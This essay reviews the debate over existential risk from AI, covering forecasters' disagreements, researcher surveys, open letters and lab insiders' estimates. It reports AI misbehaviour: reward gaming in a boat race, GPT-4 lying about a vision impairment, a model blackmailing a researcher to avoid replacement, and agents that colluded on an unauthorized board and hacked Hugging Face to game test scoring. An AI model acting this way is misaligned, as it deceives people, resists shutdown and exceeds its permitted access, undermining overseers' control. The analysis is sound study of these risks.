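A sceptic lists what would have to go wrong for humanity to die out, while a concerned participant lists what would have to go right for it to survive. If the sceptic lists five steps and gives each a 25 percent chance, given the ones before it, the probability of extinction is 0.25⁵, or about 0.1 percent. If the concerned participant lists three conditions and gives each a 90 percent chance, the probability of survival is 0.9³, or about 73 percent, which leaves 27 percent for catastrophe. The inputs are invented, but the results are close to the groups' actual initial medians,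 which were 0.1 percent for the sceptics and 25 percent for the concerned participants.

Both people's arithmetic is correct, but they disagree about what usually happens. Each assumes the usual outcome unless everything on the list happens, so discussing any single step further doesn't settle the disagreement. The sceptics started from the fact that the world mostly changes slowly and that humanity has survived for hundreds of thousands of years. The concerned group started from the fact that humans wiped out large mammals on most continents when they arrived. Both are precedents, and there is no rule for deciding which one fits the arrival of a machine more capable than people.

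The claim that survival requires many things to go right may be the one argument that the sceptics did not fully take in. A commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* noticed that this claim came first in the concerned group's own list of its best arguments. It was missing from the sceptics' list of the concerned group's arguments. The sceptics had learned the individual reasons for worry, such as instrumental convergence and the difficulty of alignment, but apparently not the starting point that made those reasons seem so strong.

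The groups also differed in how much they trusted theory. The concerned participants were more willing to rely on an argument with several steps and no direct test. The sceptics wanted to see a dangerous ability demonstrated, and one of them, Blake, said that when theory meets reality, reality usually wins. Another commenter thought this difference was a side effect of the first. Nobody has built a machine smarter than people, so anyone who predicts what one would do has to rely on theory, while a sceptic can point to the historical record.

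Another commenter replied that long, complicated arguments about the future are usually wrong, and that if this one could not move a group of smart people with good forecasting records even to 1 or 2 percent, that is a strong sign that it isn't good enough. The point has some force, particularly since the superforecasters had little to lose by changing their minds. But it is weakened by the fact that several of the sceptics said they give little weight to theoretical arguments about the distant future in general. People with that policy would have stayed near 0.1 percent whether or not this argument was sound.

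Similarly, one reader of the study suggested that if the concerned group relies on long theoretical arguments only when the subject is AI, they may be making an exception for an idea they are attached to. Rosenberg and colleagues propose testing this by giving both groups a dispute about something else and seeing whether each group treats theory the same way as it does with AI. They also want to know whether people who trust theoretical arguments make better or worse forecasts.

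## The reasons researchers give, and how well they hold up

Most of the sceptics in the Forecasting Research Institute's adversarial collaboration were general forecasters, so their doubts may differ from those of people who build AI systems. AI Impacts had already asked machine-learning researchers about their objections in the first round of ESPAI, the *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016). It included a question about how far people's concerns about future risks from AI come from misunderstandings of AI research. Of the 118 respondents who answered, 74 also described the most important misunderstandings in their own words. One person sorted these answers into categories and another checked the sorting.

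| What people get wrong, according to the researchers | Answers | Share of the 74 |
|---|---|---|
| They underestimate how far away AGI is at the current rate | 13 | 18% |
| They think AI will control us or come into conflict with us | 11 | 15% |
| They overestimate the state of the art in some other way | 10 | 14% |
| They underestimate how far AI is from general, open-ended tasks | 9 | 12% |
| They expect humans to become obsolete | 7 | 9% |
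| Fiction influences them too much | 7 | 9% |
| They expect AI to be human-like or sentient | 6 | 8% |
| They expect sudden or surprising events | 5 | 7% |
| They think AI will go outside its programming | 5 | 7% |
| Poor reporting influences them | 5 | 7% |
| They wrongly equate intelligence with something else | 4 | 5% |
| They are ignorant of AI in some other way | 4 | 5% |
| They underestimate systemic social risks | 2 | 3% |
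| They overestimate the distance to strong AI | 2 | 3% |
| Other | 12 | 16% |

The counts add up to 102 because some answers belonged in more than one category.

In a blog post about these answers, Grace (2017) suggested that the two categories about distance and the one about the state of the art express a single view. On this view, current AI looks impressive in the few examples people see, but those examples are a large part of everything it can do, and nobody knows how to make it general. If no answer counts twice, 32 of the 74 people (43 percent) held some version of this view. Far fewer disputed that an AI might come into conflict with people.

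Grace was unsure what the answers meant. The question did not specify whose concerns it was about, so one respondent might have been thinking of Stuart Russell's arguments and another of newspaper stories about killer robots. She also suspected that many AI researchers assume nobody should worry about a danger decades before it arrives, and so think that anyone who is worried expects dangerous AI soon. They would then be correcting a prediction that the person may never have made.

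Answers elsewhere in the same survey fit her suspicion. Respondents read Russell's summary of the argument that a capable system with slightly wrong objectives will protect itself and acquire resources to succeed at its task. About two thirds said the argument pointed to a problem of at least moderate importance, but only a third thought the problem was at least as valuable to work on as other problems in AI, which suggests that many thought it was real but could wait.

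The objection that powerful AI is very far off is less convincing now than it was in 2016. That year, AI Impacts asked researchers how long it would take for AI to have an even chance of matching the best students in the Putnam competition, a university mathematics contest. The median answer was 35 years. Nine years later, AI systems reached the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. The two contests differ, and respondents were too optimistic about some other tasks, such as folding laundry as fast as a shop assistant, which they expected within about six years. But anyone who still dismisses the risk because AGI is distant needs newer evidence than researchers' general impression from 2016.

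### Present harms and limited attention

In May 2023, hundreds of researchers and executives signed a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. A week later, Andrew Ng, one of the best-known teachers of machine learning, told his newsletter's readers in *Existential Risk?* (2023) that he struggled to see how AI could pose any meaningful risk of extinction. He recognized other risks, including bias, inaccurate outputs, lost jobs and concentrated power, but expected AI's benefits to be much greater.

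Ng said that he respected some of the signatories and planned to talk to people who might explain the danger to him. So his letter is better evidence that a leading researcher had not yet heard a convincing mechanism than that none exists. He also cited the investor Marc Andreessen's point that new technologies have repeatedly caused moral panics. People once feared that lifts would cause brain fever and that recorded sound would harm babies. A long run of false alarms is a good reason to be suspicious of the next alarm. But Ng himself noticed that the current fear is different because prominent scientists in the field share it.

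*The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, by Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues, made a more complete case for giving the danger low priority in the magazine *Noema* in July 2023. They accept that a rogue superintelligence could in principle kill everyone, but consider it extremely unlikely and argue only that it doesn't belong among the world's top priorities. In their view, governments pass a limited number of laws each year, academics can't study every danger, and people tend to pay attention to whatever others are already discussing. Time spent on extinction therefore takes time away from surveillance, disinformation and military misuse, which are already causing harm.

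Richards and colleagues compare the opposing view to Pascal's wager, the argument that we should believe in God because hell, however unlikely, would be infinitely bad. If extinction counts as infinitely bad, any probability above zero makes it more important than everything else. Societies don't usually set priorities this way. Richards and colleagues point out that an asteroid could also wipe out humanity, yet governments spend relatively little on preventing this because a large impact is so improbable.

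In *Big bang, low bar* (2024), the philosopher Huw Price replies to a similar argument in a *Nature* editorial. He proposes a rule from ordinary safety work: the worse a possible failure would be, the less likely it has to be before we can ignore it. The rule doesn't require infinite losses. With eight billion people alive, a 1-in-100,000 chance that all of them die amounts to 80,000 expected deaths, which is a large number but can be compared with other problems.

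Price bases a rough upper limit on acceptable risk on commercial aviation, which has about one serious accident for every 10 million flights. ESPAI's 2023 median of 5 percent is 500,000 times as high. Even if researchers' answers were a thousand times too high, the risk would still be 500 times Price's limit.

Price's rule works well against people who want to drop the subject altogether, but less well against Richards and colleagues, who say that some research on unlikely extinction events is worthwhile. The rule is a reason to take a danger seriously, but it doesn't settle how much to spend on it. That also depends on how much the spending would reduce the danger. If a million dollars would prevent a great deal of fraud, and nobody can say how much it would reduce the risk of extinction, it may be better to spend it on preventing fraud, even if extinction is the larger risk.

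Richards and colleagues also argue that most AI researchers can't really believe in the danger, because they keep working and wouldn't want governments to destroy their data centres. But people often continue with work they consider risky. In ESPAI's 2024 round, respondents who put the chance of catastrophe at 10 percent or more outnumbered those who wanted slower progress, so wanting to continue is poor evidence that someone thinks the risk is tiny.

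### Does talk of extinction crowd out other harms?

The claim that extinction is a lower priority is separate from the claim that discussing it distracts people from present harms. The second claim is about cause and effect and can be checked.

Swoboda and colleagues set out the argument that talk of existential risk increases hype and investment, lets technology executives dominate policy discussions, helps companies direct public debate towards the future, and leads politicians to legislate about future systems instead of current ones. They found little support for any of these four effects. For example, investment in generative AI rose nearly eightfold between 2022 and 2023, but the success of ChatGPT is a simpler explanation than talk of existential risk, and it probably also explains the increase in concern about extinction.

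Swoboda and colleagues also doubt that companies would choose such a strategy. Tobacco and energy companies have usually minimised the dangers of their products, and a company that tells politicians its product might kill everyone invites regulation. On legislation, their best example is California, where in 2024 Governor Gavin Newsom signed several bills on current problems such as deepfakes but vetoed one on catastrophic risks from the largest models. However, lawmakers, officials and campaigners still spent months on the vetoed bill, and Swoboda and colleagues can't say how that time would otherwise have been spent.

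Experiments can isolate the effect of the message. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Some participants read five headlines with short introductions about AI as a threat to humanity. Others read about its immediate harms or its benefits, and a control group read nothing. Everyone then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely those outcomes were, or how much impact they would have.

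The existential headlines made people rate AI as more capable of causing a catastrophe, by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. They did not consistently reduce concern about immediate harms, which every group considered more likely than existential ones. The second study did find some evidence of distraction, as people who had read the existential headlines rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. After a correction for the large number of tests, this narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.051). When Hoes and Gilardi repeated the measurement in a third study, the difference was 0.11 points in the other direction, which could easily be chance.

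This is fairly strong evidence that a few alarming headlines don't make the public care less about bias or misinformation. But Richards and colleagues were mainly concerned about limited budgets and legislative time. The ratings don't measure how people would divide these among dangers, because a participant can rate every danger nine out of ten. A study of how regulators or funding bodies divided their time before and after 2023 would test that concern more directly.

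Swoboda and colleagues do find conflict over particular measures plausible. Cleaning biased and toxic material out of training data is a sensible response to some current harms, but on some views of existential risk it would achieve very little. Richards and colleagues give the reverse example of limits on the open release of AI models, which could help prevent an uncontrollable system from spreading but could also make AI less transparent and protect monopolies. Such disagreements would remain even if every danger got enough attention.

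### Whether there would be time to intervene

The case for waiting is much stronger if people can see the danger coming. According to Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real—and what should we do about them?* (2025), Ng compared worrying about existential risk to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. The comparison works because a Martian city would fill up slowly and its population would be easy to count.

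Richards and colleagues argue that AI would give similar warning. They say that one species drives another extinct by competing with it for resources, hunting it or changing its environment, and that AI does none of these things on its own. AI relies on people for electricity, chips, mines and data centres, so a superintelligence would have a reason to keep people alive, much as people have a reason to preserve the plants that produce their oxygen. AI could do without people only in a fully automated economy, and each major step towards one would give people a chance to reconsider.

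One of the examples Richards and colleagues give weakens their argument. They mention that the spread of plants in the Late Devonian probably helped cause a mass extinction by changing the atmosphere, and use this to show that superior intelligence does not decide which species survive. But the example also shows that one form of life can destroy others without hostility or a plan.

The comparison with oxygen-producing plants is also less reassuring than it seems. Humans preserve plants without giving them any say. A superintelligence that kept people alive for their labour could still have taken permanent control of the future, which is an existential catastrophe under the definition that ESPAI and most of the philosophical literature use. Its dependence on people would also protect them only while it lasted, and a system that understood its position could cooperate until robots could run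 the power stations.

Swoboda and colleagues divide the checkpoints into those before and those after a superintelligence exists. They are pessimistic about the later ones because, they argue, a superintelligence could make money on financial markets, manipulate people, break into critical systems and copy itself to many places before anyone tried to turn it off. But they define superintelligence as cognitive ability far beyond that of humans, and it doesn't follow that such a system could do all these things quickly or without anyone noticing. If it needed a factory, for example, it would still have to wait for one to be built. Their reply is a convincing reason not to rely on an off switch, but it doesn't show that the switch would fail.

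They are more optimistic about checkpoints before a superintelligence exists, but these work only if developers recognize that they are about to build something dangerous and competitors agree not to build it. Models have often gained abilities that their makers did not predict, and no leading laboratory joined the six-month pause that the Future of Life Institute proposed in 2023. Axios's *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI has since paused some training of its latest models for two weeks. But it is much easier for a company to pause briefly after an accident than for rivals to agree never to build a profitable product.

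In 2016, Eric Schmidt, then the chairman of Google's parent company, suggested that if an AI tried to wipe people out, they would notice and turn the computers off. He has since become more worried, mainly about misuse. The hacking by OpenAI's agents was a small test of his suggestion. The agents attacked Hugging Face from 11 to 13 July 2026, and Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. People did notice and step in, but by OpenAI's account, it identified its own agents as the likely attackers only on 20 July, a week after the attack ended.

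A related argument is that AI becomes dangerous because people are careless, greedy or too trusting. On this view, we should address those failings, which we have good reason to do anyway, and there is little need to study scenarios about superintelligence. Swoboda and colleagues answer that the premise is either doubtful or empty. Researchers working independently could each act reasonably and still produce something dangerous together. If we call that a human failing too, then every technological accident is one, and the argument no longer helps us decide what to do.

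The practical half of the argument is better than this reply suggests. Many measures against human carelessness, such as better security and independent inspections, would also help against misaligned AI. But we need to know what an AI might do before we can tell which kinds of carelessness matter. For example, a security team that expects each test agent to work alone has little reason to look for hundreds of them sharing notes.

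### Evidence from systems that exist

Many sceptics say that the arguments rest on thought experiments. An interviewee from the arts and humanities in the 2022 study *Expert views about missing AI narratives* found the stories about AGI in books by Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom wonderful and easy to talk about, but said that being easy to talk about does not make something the greatest risk.

Yann LeCun makes the best-known technical version of this objection, arguing that current language models lack much of what general intelligence requires. In an essay quoted by Brookings, he and the computer scientist Jacob Browning say that a system trained on language alone would never approximate human intelligence, however long it trained. LeCun expects general intelligence to take years or decades and to arrive gradually. He also doubts that an intelligent machine would want power. In a 2019 essay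 for Scientific American, *Don't Fear the Terminator*, he and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador argued that humans have a drive to survive and dominate because they evolved, whereas machines did not.

Many researchers share his doubt about current methods. AAAI (2025) surveyed its community for a report on the future of AI research by a panel of 24 researchers, including Stuart Russell, Thomas Dietterich and Oren Etzioni. According to Brookings, 76 percent of respondents thought it unlikely or very unlikely that "scaling up current AI approaches" would produce AGI. Two thirds of the 475 respondents were academics and about a fifth were students.

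The 76 percent figure may be based on fewer than 475 people. Respondents chose which topics to answer questions about, and only slightly over 55 percent chose reasoning. Answers on that topic suggest why so many doubted scaling. About 62 percent thought that at least half of the techniques needed for human-level reasoning would have to be symbolic, meaning based on explicit rules and logic. Today's leading models are neural networks that learn from data, so these respondents expected a substantial change of method.

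This forecast is about only one route to AGI, and a researcher can expect scaling to fail and something else to succeed, as LeCun does. ESPAI's respondents gave even odds of high-level machine intelligence by 2042, so doubts about scaling did not lead researchers as a group to expect a very long wait. The forecast also does not address danger, and Van der Weij notes in *Teun van der Weij's Shortform* that 77 percent in the same survey put designing AI with an acceptable balance of risks and benefits ahead of pursuing AGI directly.

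The forecast is also hard to check. Since 2024, companies have trained models to reason step by step and to act as agents, and people can disagree about whether this is scaling or a new approach. If AGI arrives in 2035 through a mixture of old and new methods, both sides could claim to have been right.

If LeCun is correct, though, safety researchers may learn little about a system that works differently by studying how language models deceive their testers. That is a good reason to spend some effort on general questions about goals and oversight, as well as on current models.

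Brookings added in July 2025 that progress had slowed and that there was "not a shred of evidence" that AI agents were close to doing AI research at the level of a human technician. Both claims are out of date. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the performance of AI models, reports in *AI capabilities progress has sped up* that the leading models improved faster after April 2024 than before. In September 2026, Anthropic wrote in a post on measuring the pace of AI development that its model Claude, under human supervision, had led 26 percent of the company's AI research and development work in August. That figure is some evidence against the second claim, though it needs independent confirmation because Anthropic used its own models to produce it.

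Brookings is more useful on whether a machine needs desires to be dangerous. It describes AI models as tools that do only what people tell them, but accepts that a badly specified task can still lead to serious trouble. In one well-known case, a system meant to learn to win a boat race instead learned to go in circles collecting points. In another, testers told GPT-4 to hire a person to get it past a check designed to keep out bots, and it told the worker that it had a vision impairment. Five of the 2016 respondents said worried people mistakenly think AI will go outside its programming, but neither of these systems had to do so.

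These examples also weaken the argument from evolution. In Russell's summary, a system protects itself to finish its task, so it needs no survival instinct. It needs no consciousness either. Brookings also reports the philosopher Shannon Vallor's point that language models cannot feel pain, which may well be true but does not count against Russell's argument.

In May 2025 Anthropic published a test that came close to Russell's case. As Brookings describes it, a model sometimes threatened to reveal a researcher's extramarital affair if he shut it down. The researcher and the affair were fictional, and Anthropic had designed the scenario to leave the model few other ways to avoid replacement. The test shows that a model can choose blackmail under pressure, but it does not measure how often such a situation would arise in ordinary use.

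The attack on Hugging Face was different because the target was a real company. METR, which investigated independently, reported in August 2026 that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorized board. By METR's account, the roughly 700 agents that joined the attack focused less on stealing the test's answers than on how the test was scored.

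The table compares the incident with each premise of the standard argument.

| Premise | How the incident bears on it |
|---|---|
| People will build goal-directed AI that far exceeds human abilities | Partial support: the agents pursued a goal over many steps and worked together, but human hackers also break into companies |
| The goals of such a system may be wrong | Some support: the agents worked on the scoring in a way the testers had not intended, though they may not have had any goal beyond the test |
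| Wrong goals give a system reasons to seek power | Support for a weaker claim: the agents took access that nobody had given them because it was useful for their task |
| Humans may fail to correct the system in time | Mixed: OpenAI was slow to identify its agents, but then moved to contain them |
| The loss could be permanent | None |

The incident most strongly supports the step from goals to means. The agents pursued an ordinary aim, understanding a test better, by doing something harmful that nobody had asked for. Instrumental convergence predicts such behaviour, and after July 2026 it is no longer reasonable to say it happens only in thought experiments. But the incident provides no evidence about whether humanity could permanently lose its position.

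A sceptic can fairly add that a hacking test is where we would most expect to see hacking. OpenAI had asked the agents to break into something, and they chose the wrong target. It would be stronger evidence if a system that schedules hospital appointments started acquiring access it did not need, because nothing about its task would encourage that behaviour.

### Undefined terms and untested numbers

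Some researchers have no fixed view of the danger but object to how people argue about it. Swoboda and colleagues found undefined terms on both sides of the debate. In *Unmasking AI*, the computer scientist Joy Buolamwini moves between lethal weapons, deaths of individuals and structural violence without clearly separating them. Yoshua Bengio, who is worried about extinction, uses "catastrophic risk", "extreme risk" and "existential threat" interchangeably in one article.

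Swoboda and colleagues propose using "existential risk" mainly for extinction. That would make arguments easier to follow but leave out permanent disempowerment, the outcome that gradual loss of control is most likely to produce. It would be better to keep the broad term and have writers state which outcome they mean. Richards and colleagues make a similar complaint about "superintelligence", arguing that intelligence takes many forms and may not reduce to scores on a set of tasks. The complaint is fair, but the argument for existential risk requires only a system that is better than people at the skills that matter for gaining control, such as planning, persuasion and hacking.

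Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, made the most thorough objection to the probabilities in a 2024 essay, *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*. They consider three ways to estimate a probability. An insurer can count how often something has happened in a set of similar cases, called a reference class. An engineer can calculate the probability from a tested model of how the thing works. If neither is possible, someone can make a judgement, which we can trust to the extent that they have judged similar cases well before.

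Narayanan and Kapoor argue that precedent, tested theory and a forecaster's record can each justify a probability estimate, but that all three fail for extinction from AI. It has never happened, so the estimate depends largely on which precedent we choose, as it did in the adversarial collaboration. There is no tested theory of how a superintelligent system would behave, and nobody has a record of correct forecasts about similar events. They conclude that governments shouldn't base policy on such estimates.

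This is the best of the sceptical arguments, because it doesn't depend on any prediction about AI. Swoboda and colleagues note, for a different purpose, that Geoffrey Hinton and LeCun are both leading experts and disagree so widely about the danger that at least one of them must be fundamentally wrong. This supports the sceptical argument, because such a wide disagreement is a reason not to trust either expert's judgement of the danger.

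But Narayanan and Kapoor's objection applies to low estimates as much as to high ones. Richards and colleagues call extinction by a rogue AI "extremely unlikely", and Brookings calls the prospect of general intelligence "remote". Neither claim is based on a reference class or a tested model, so someone who accepts the objection can't rely on these reassurances any more than on the 5 percent estimate.

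The usual reply is that decisions imply probabilities whether or not anyone writes them down. Suppose a government could halve the risk of extinction from AI for $1 billion. If it values each of eight billion lives at $1 million, extinction would cost 8 × 10¹⁵ dollars, so the measure is worth buying when

(p / 2) × 8 × 10¹⁵ > 10⁹

and therefore when p, the probability of extinction, is greater than about 1 in 4 million. A government that refuses is acting as if the risk were lower than that, or as if the measure wouldn't work.

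Price makes the same point without the arithmetic. Risk managers regularly have to work with rough and disputed estimates, because doing nothing is also a choice. Before the Space Shuttle *Challenger* exploded in 1986, NASA's managers aimed for a 1-in-100,000 risk of catastrophic failure, while engineers surveyed later by the physicist Richard Feynman put the risk at around 1 in 100. No large trials had been run to establish the true figure, but the engineers' warnings before the launch still deserved attention. The comparison is limited because, as Price accepts, those engineers had designed the part that failed, and nobody has designed a superintelligence.

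The reply shows that governments can't avoid making a judgement, but not that a survey median is a good basis for it. In the example, most of the uncertainty may be about whether the measure would halve the risk, and no survey of researchers has measured that. Price also relies on numbers when he dismisses the worry that his rule would let any imaginable disaster dominate policy. He says that the probabilities people have claimed for AI are far from tiny, but those are the kind of estimates that Narayanan and Kapoor distrust.

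Narayanan and Kapoor prefer policies that make sense across a wide range of risk estimates. For example, requiring companies to report serious incidents costs little and would be useful whether the chance of extinction is one in a million or one in ten. A ban on training larger models would be a very expensive mistake if the risk is tiny, but might be well worth the cost if the risk is 10 percent. Governments can therefore adopt cheap measures before the dispute about probabilities is settled, but nobody has found a way to avoid that dispute when deciding on costly ones.

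Critics also complain that researchers have no agreed programme of work on the problem. Richards and colleagues say that predicting how a superintelligence might manipulate people could be intellectually interesting but offers no concrete steps for preventing that manipulation. They prefer to work on manipulation by existing systems, through public education and detection software. The lack of an agreed programme would explain why many respondents in 2016 thought Russell's problem was important but few thought it especially valuable to work on.

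The complaint is weaker now that conferences accept hundreds of papers a year on interpretability, alignment training and related subjects, so someone who wants to start has plenty of specific problems to choose from. But developers still have no accepted way to show that a system more capable than its testers is safe, as an engineer can show by calculation that a bridge will carry its load. Researchers can show that a new method makes a model easier to interpret than last year's method did, but they can't say how much further the field has to go.

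## How opinion compares with the visibility of the arguments

Between 2015 and 2026, existential risk from AI moved from specialist forums to front pages. If researchers had given it low probabilities because they had never heard of it, their answers should have risen as it became better known. The median answer in ESPAI, the AI Impacts survey, stayed at 5 percent from 2016 to 2023, through the first big burst of publicity, and reached 10 percent in December 2024, well before the second burst.

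### What people put their names to

In January 2015 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter calling for research to make AI "robust and beneficial". CSER's *Open Letter for Robust AI Research* (2015), a notice from a Cambridge centre that studies existential risk, mentions more than 70 early signatories, including Stuart Russell, Nick Bostrom and the founders of DeepMind. Nearly 7,000 people had signed by the time *AI Magazine* reprinted the letter (2015), and the institute's page for *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015) now shows 11,251 signatures. Galef (2015), in *AI Leaders Sign Open Letter*, lists 13 outlets that covered the letter, from the BBC to *Industry Week*.

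A researcher who signed agreed only that such research was important and timely, so Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Thomas Dietterich did not contradict themselves by what they did later. Eight years after signing, Agüera y Arcas co-wrote the *Noema* essay that gave extinction low priority. Dietterich, who signed as president of AAAI, later refused to answer ESPAI because he thought its questions took a doomer's perspective.

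In March 2023, about a week after OpenAI released GPT-4, the same institute published an open letter calling for a pause of at least six months in training more powerful systems. Russell, Yoshua Bengio and Elon Musk signed it. The letter raised the loss of control over civilization, but also propaganda and lost jobs, so someone could sign it without worrying about extinction.

In May 2023, the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit organization, released a one-sentence statement that reducing "the risk of extinction from A.I." should be a global priority. Roose (2023), in *A.I. Poses 'Risk of Extinction,' Industry Leaders Warn*, counted more than 350 signatories, including top executives from three leading AI companies. The 22-word statement does not give a probability, describe a mechanism or propose a policy.

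In October 2025, more than 2,000 people called for a ban on developing superintelligence. According to The Daily Beast's *'Godfathers of AI' Warn Superintelligence Could Trigger Human Extinction*, Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton signed alongside royals, television personalities and Steve Bannon, a former White House strategist. Most signatories can't be cited as experts, but the list shows how far the subject had spread.

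Nine months later, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026) gathered 1,171 signatures from employees of frontier AI companies within about a day, including those of Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. The signatories warned of "a real risk" that AI would advance faster than people could understand or control it, and asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing the automation of AI research.

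Zvi points out in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that the employees were requesting the ability to slow down, not an immediate slowdown. He thinks the organisers avoided spelling out the full existential threat so that people with different views of it could sign. Some of the coverage missed the distinction between being able to slow down and slowing down now. Gold (2026), in *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown*, wrote that the staff had urged the government to slow development, and the L.A. Times described a request for a global slowdown. Metz and Ghaffary, in *More than 1,100 workers of AI firms calls on US govt*, more accurately described an effort to set the pace "if needed".

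The signatories' comments also differ in ways that a count of signatures doesn't show. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote that "to survive, we must coordinate to slow down the race". John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder now at another company, said he signed to help establish common knowledge that coordination might become necessary.

Nobody has published how many employees saw the letter and decided not to sign, so we can't infer from its 1,171 signatures what share of staff agreed. ESPAI's response rate, by contrast, is low but known. Signature counts are also a poor measure of publicity, since they depend on who may sign and how long a letter stays open. The 2015 letter eventually collected about thirty times as many names as the extinction statement had on its first day. The content clearly changed over the decade, from "potential pitfalls" in 2015 to extinction in 2023 and a ban in 2025.

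### Estimates from inside the laboratories

In early September 2026 Jacob Coxon, who had also worked at OpenAI, resigned from Anthropic with a post on X. He wrote that the people building AI believe it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) quotes him as saying that executives who choose sensible phrasing for the press express fear in private. The L.A. Times reported that the debate that followed made headlines and drew in many people outside the field.

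Down To Earth's *'We really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans'* mentions earlier resignations, including departures from OpenAI in 2024 and two more resignations in 2026. Alex Turner, known for his theorem on power-seeking, was one of those who left in 2026, though he left Google DeepMind because it had permitted "killer drones". Coxon's resignation was different because senior colleagues who stayed at Anthropic publicly agreed with him. Some of them gave numbers, adding to the older estimates.

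| Person | Position | Estimate | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evan Hubinger | alignment-science lead at Anthropic | more than 10% | AI kills all humans within the next decade |
| Neel Nanda | research scientist at Google DeepMind | at least 10% | human extinction |
| Geoffrey Irving | formerly at OpenAI and DeepMind, now at the nonprofit Resolution | about 50% | human extinction |
| Geoffrey Hinton | Nobel laureate, left Google in 2023 | 10–20% | human extinction |
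| Elon Musk | founder of xAI | up to 20% | human extinction |
| Dario Amodei | chief executive of Anthropic | 25% | things go very badly |

Hubinger gave his figure in reply to Coxon. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) gives the figures for Hinton, Musk and Amodei, and a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post, *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*, gives Nanda's. Irving compared the odds to a coin toss in a video described in an Italian article, Punto Informatico's *Superintelligenza artificiale*.

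The estimates are less alike than they look, partly because people mean different things by "doom", as Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) shows. Amodei's 25 percent could include futures in which nobody dies. The time limits differ too. ESPAI's general question has none, so Hubinger's 10 percent within a decade is a more alarming claim than the median researcher's 10 percent over all future time. The L.A. Times summary made Hubinger's claim more alarming still by changing "within the next decade" to "this decade", which cut about six years from his time limit.

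Others declined to give a figure. Samuel Marks, who leads work on scalable oversight at Anthropic, said extinction or something similarly bad could happen in the next few years, and that more senior employees tend to be more concerned. Paul Christiano, who had long expected AI to develop gradually enough for people to make it safe, now saw "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control very soon, according to Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (2026). He announced that he was joining the safety team of OpenAI's nonprofit arm. His statement is perhaps the most informative of these, because he had a reputation for moderation and changed his mind in public.

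The videos with Irving and Nanda came from Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies the dangers of AI. It filmed 22 current and former AI lab employees and had published 12 of the interviews when SmartMania reported on them. Palisade acknowledges that it found people through its own contacts, that those with something to say were more likely to accept, and that its sample had too many safety team members to be representative of the companies. The videos show what these employees think, but they can't be used to estimate how many of their colleagues agree.

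Some readers took the warnings as advertising. Axios reports that many people saw Hubinger's post as either a blunder or "fear marketing", weeks before a share sale that could value Anthropic at $2 trillion. But Hubinger also wrote that Anthropic had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence, which a company would be unlikely to advertise. Coxon and Irving no longer worked for the companies they were describing. Mary Phuong of Google DeepMind told viewers to distrust her because the laboratory pays her. Listeners should discount what she says for that reason, though her employer would more obviously benefit if she reassured them. The warnings were probably sincere, but the numbers in them could still be inaccurate.

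Other critics accepted that the warning was sincere but disputed its conclusion. A Pentagon official dismissed it as a "doom loop", according to The Next Web's *AI researchers back an extinction warning as the Pentagon rejects it*. Hall consulted security experts for *AI insiders fear extinction. Security experts see a familiar fight*, and they thought the incidents on record called for tighter oversight rather than panic. In *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims AI could kill us all by 2030*, Forlini (2026) objected that Coxon had not said what anyone should do.

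### Survey answers before and after the publicity

The table lists the main public events alongside answers to ESPAI's outcome question (an extremely bad long-run result) and its general question (extinction or permanent disempowerment).

| Year | Public events | Outcome question, median | General question, median and mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2014–2016 | *Superintelligence*; the letter on robust and beneficial AI | 5% (2016) | not asked |
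| 2022 | none comparable before ChatGPT in November | 5% | 5%, 15.7% |
| 2023 | the pause letter; the extinction statement | 5% | 5%, 16.2% |
| 2024 | resignations from OpenAI; an article on extreme risks in *Science* | not given | 10%, 18.3% (December) |
| 2025 | the call to ban superintelligence | no round | no round |
| 2026 | the attack on Hugging Face; *Pacing the Frontier*; Coxon's resignation | no round | no round |

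No single measure of attention covers these years. Google searches about existential risk rose sharply in the spring of 2023 and fell back within months, while the yearly number of scholarly documents mentioning such risks rose much more steadily. The surveys don't provide a single measure of opinion either. The results that stayed flat from 2016 are for the outcome question, and the 10 percent median is for the general question, which AI Impacts first used in 2022.

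The best comparison is between AI Impacts' 2022 and 2023 surveys, which used the same wording. The first ran before ChatGPT was released, and the second ran in the autumn after the extinction statement. The mean answer to the general question rose by half a point, while the mean answer to the question about people's inability to control AI fell by 1.1 points.

These samples are too small to rule out a modest effect. Only 162 people answered the control question in 2022, and about 660 did in 2023. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* gives the standard deviation of researchers' answers to the general question as 23 percentage points. If answers to the control question were equally spread out, the standard error of the change is

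√(23²/162 + 23²/660) ≈ 2.0 points

The true change could then be anything from a fall of about 5 points to a rise of about 3. A year of unusually heavy publicity probably didn't raise the average estimate by 5 points or more, but it could have raised it by 2.

The later rise is also uncertain, much more so than "the median doubled" suggests. The mean answer to the general extinction question rose by 2.1 points. If about half of the 1,489 people who answered an extinction question in December 2024 saw the general one, as in 2023, the standard error of that change is about 1.05 points. The rise is twice the standard error, which is right at the usual threshold for statistical significance.

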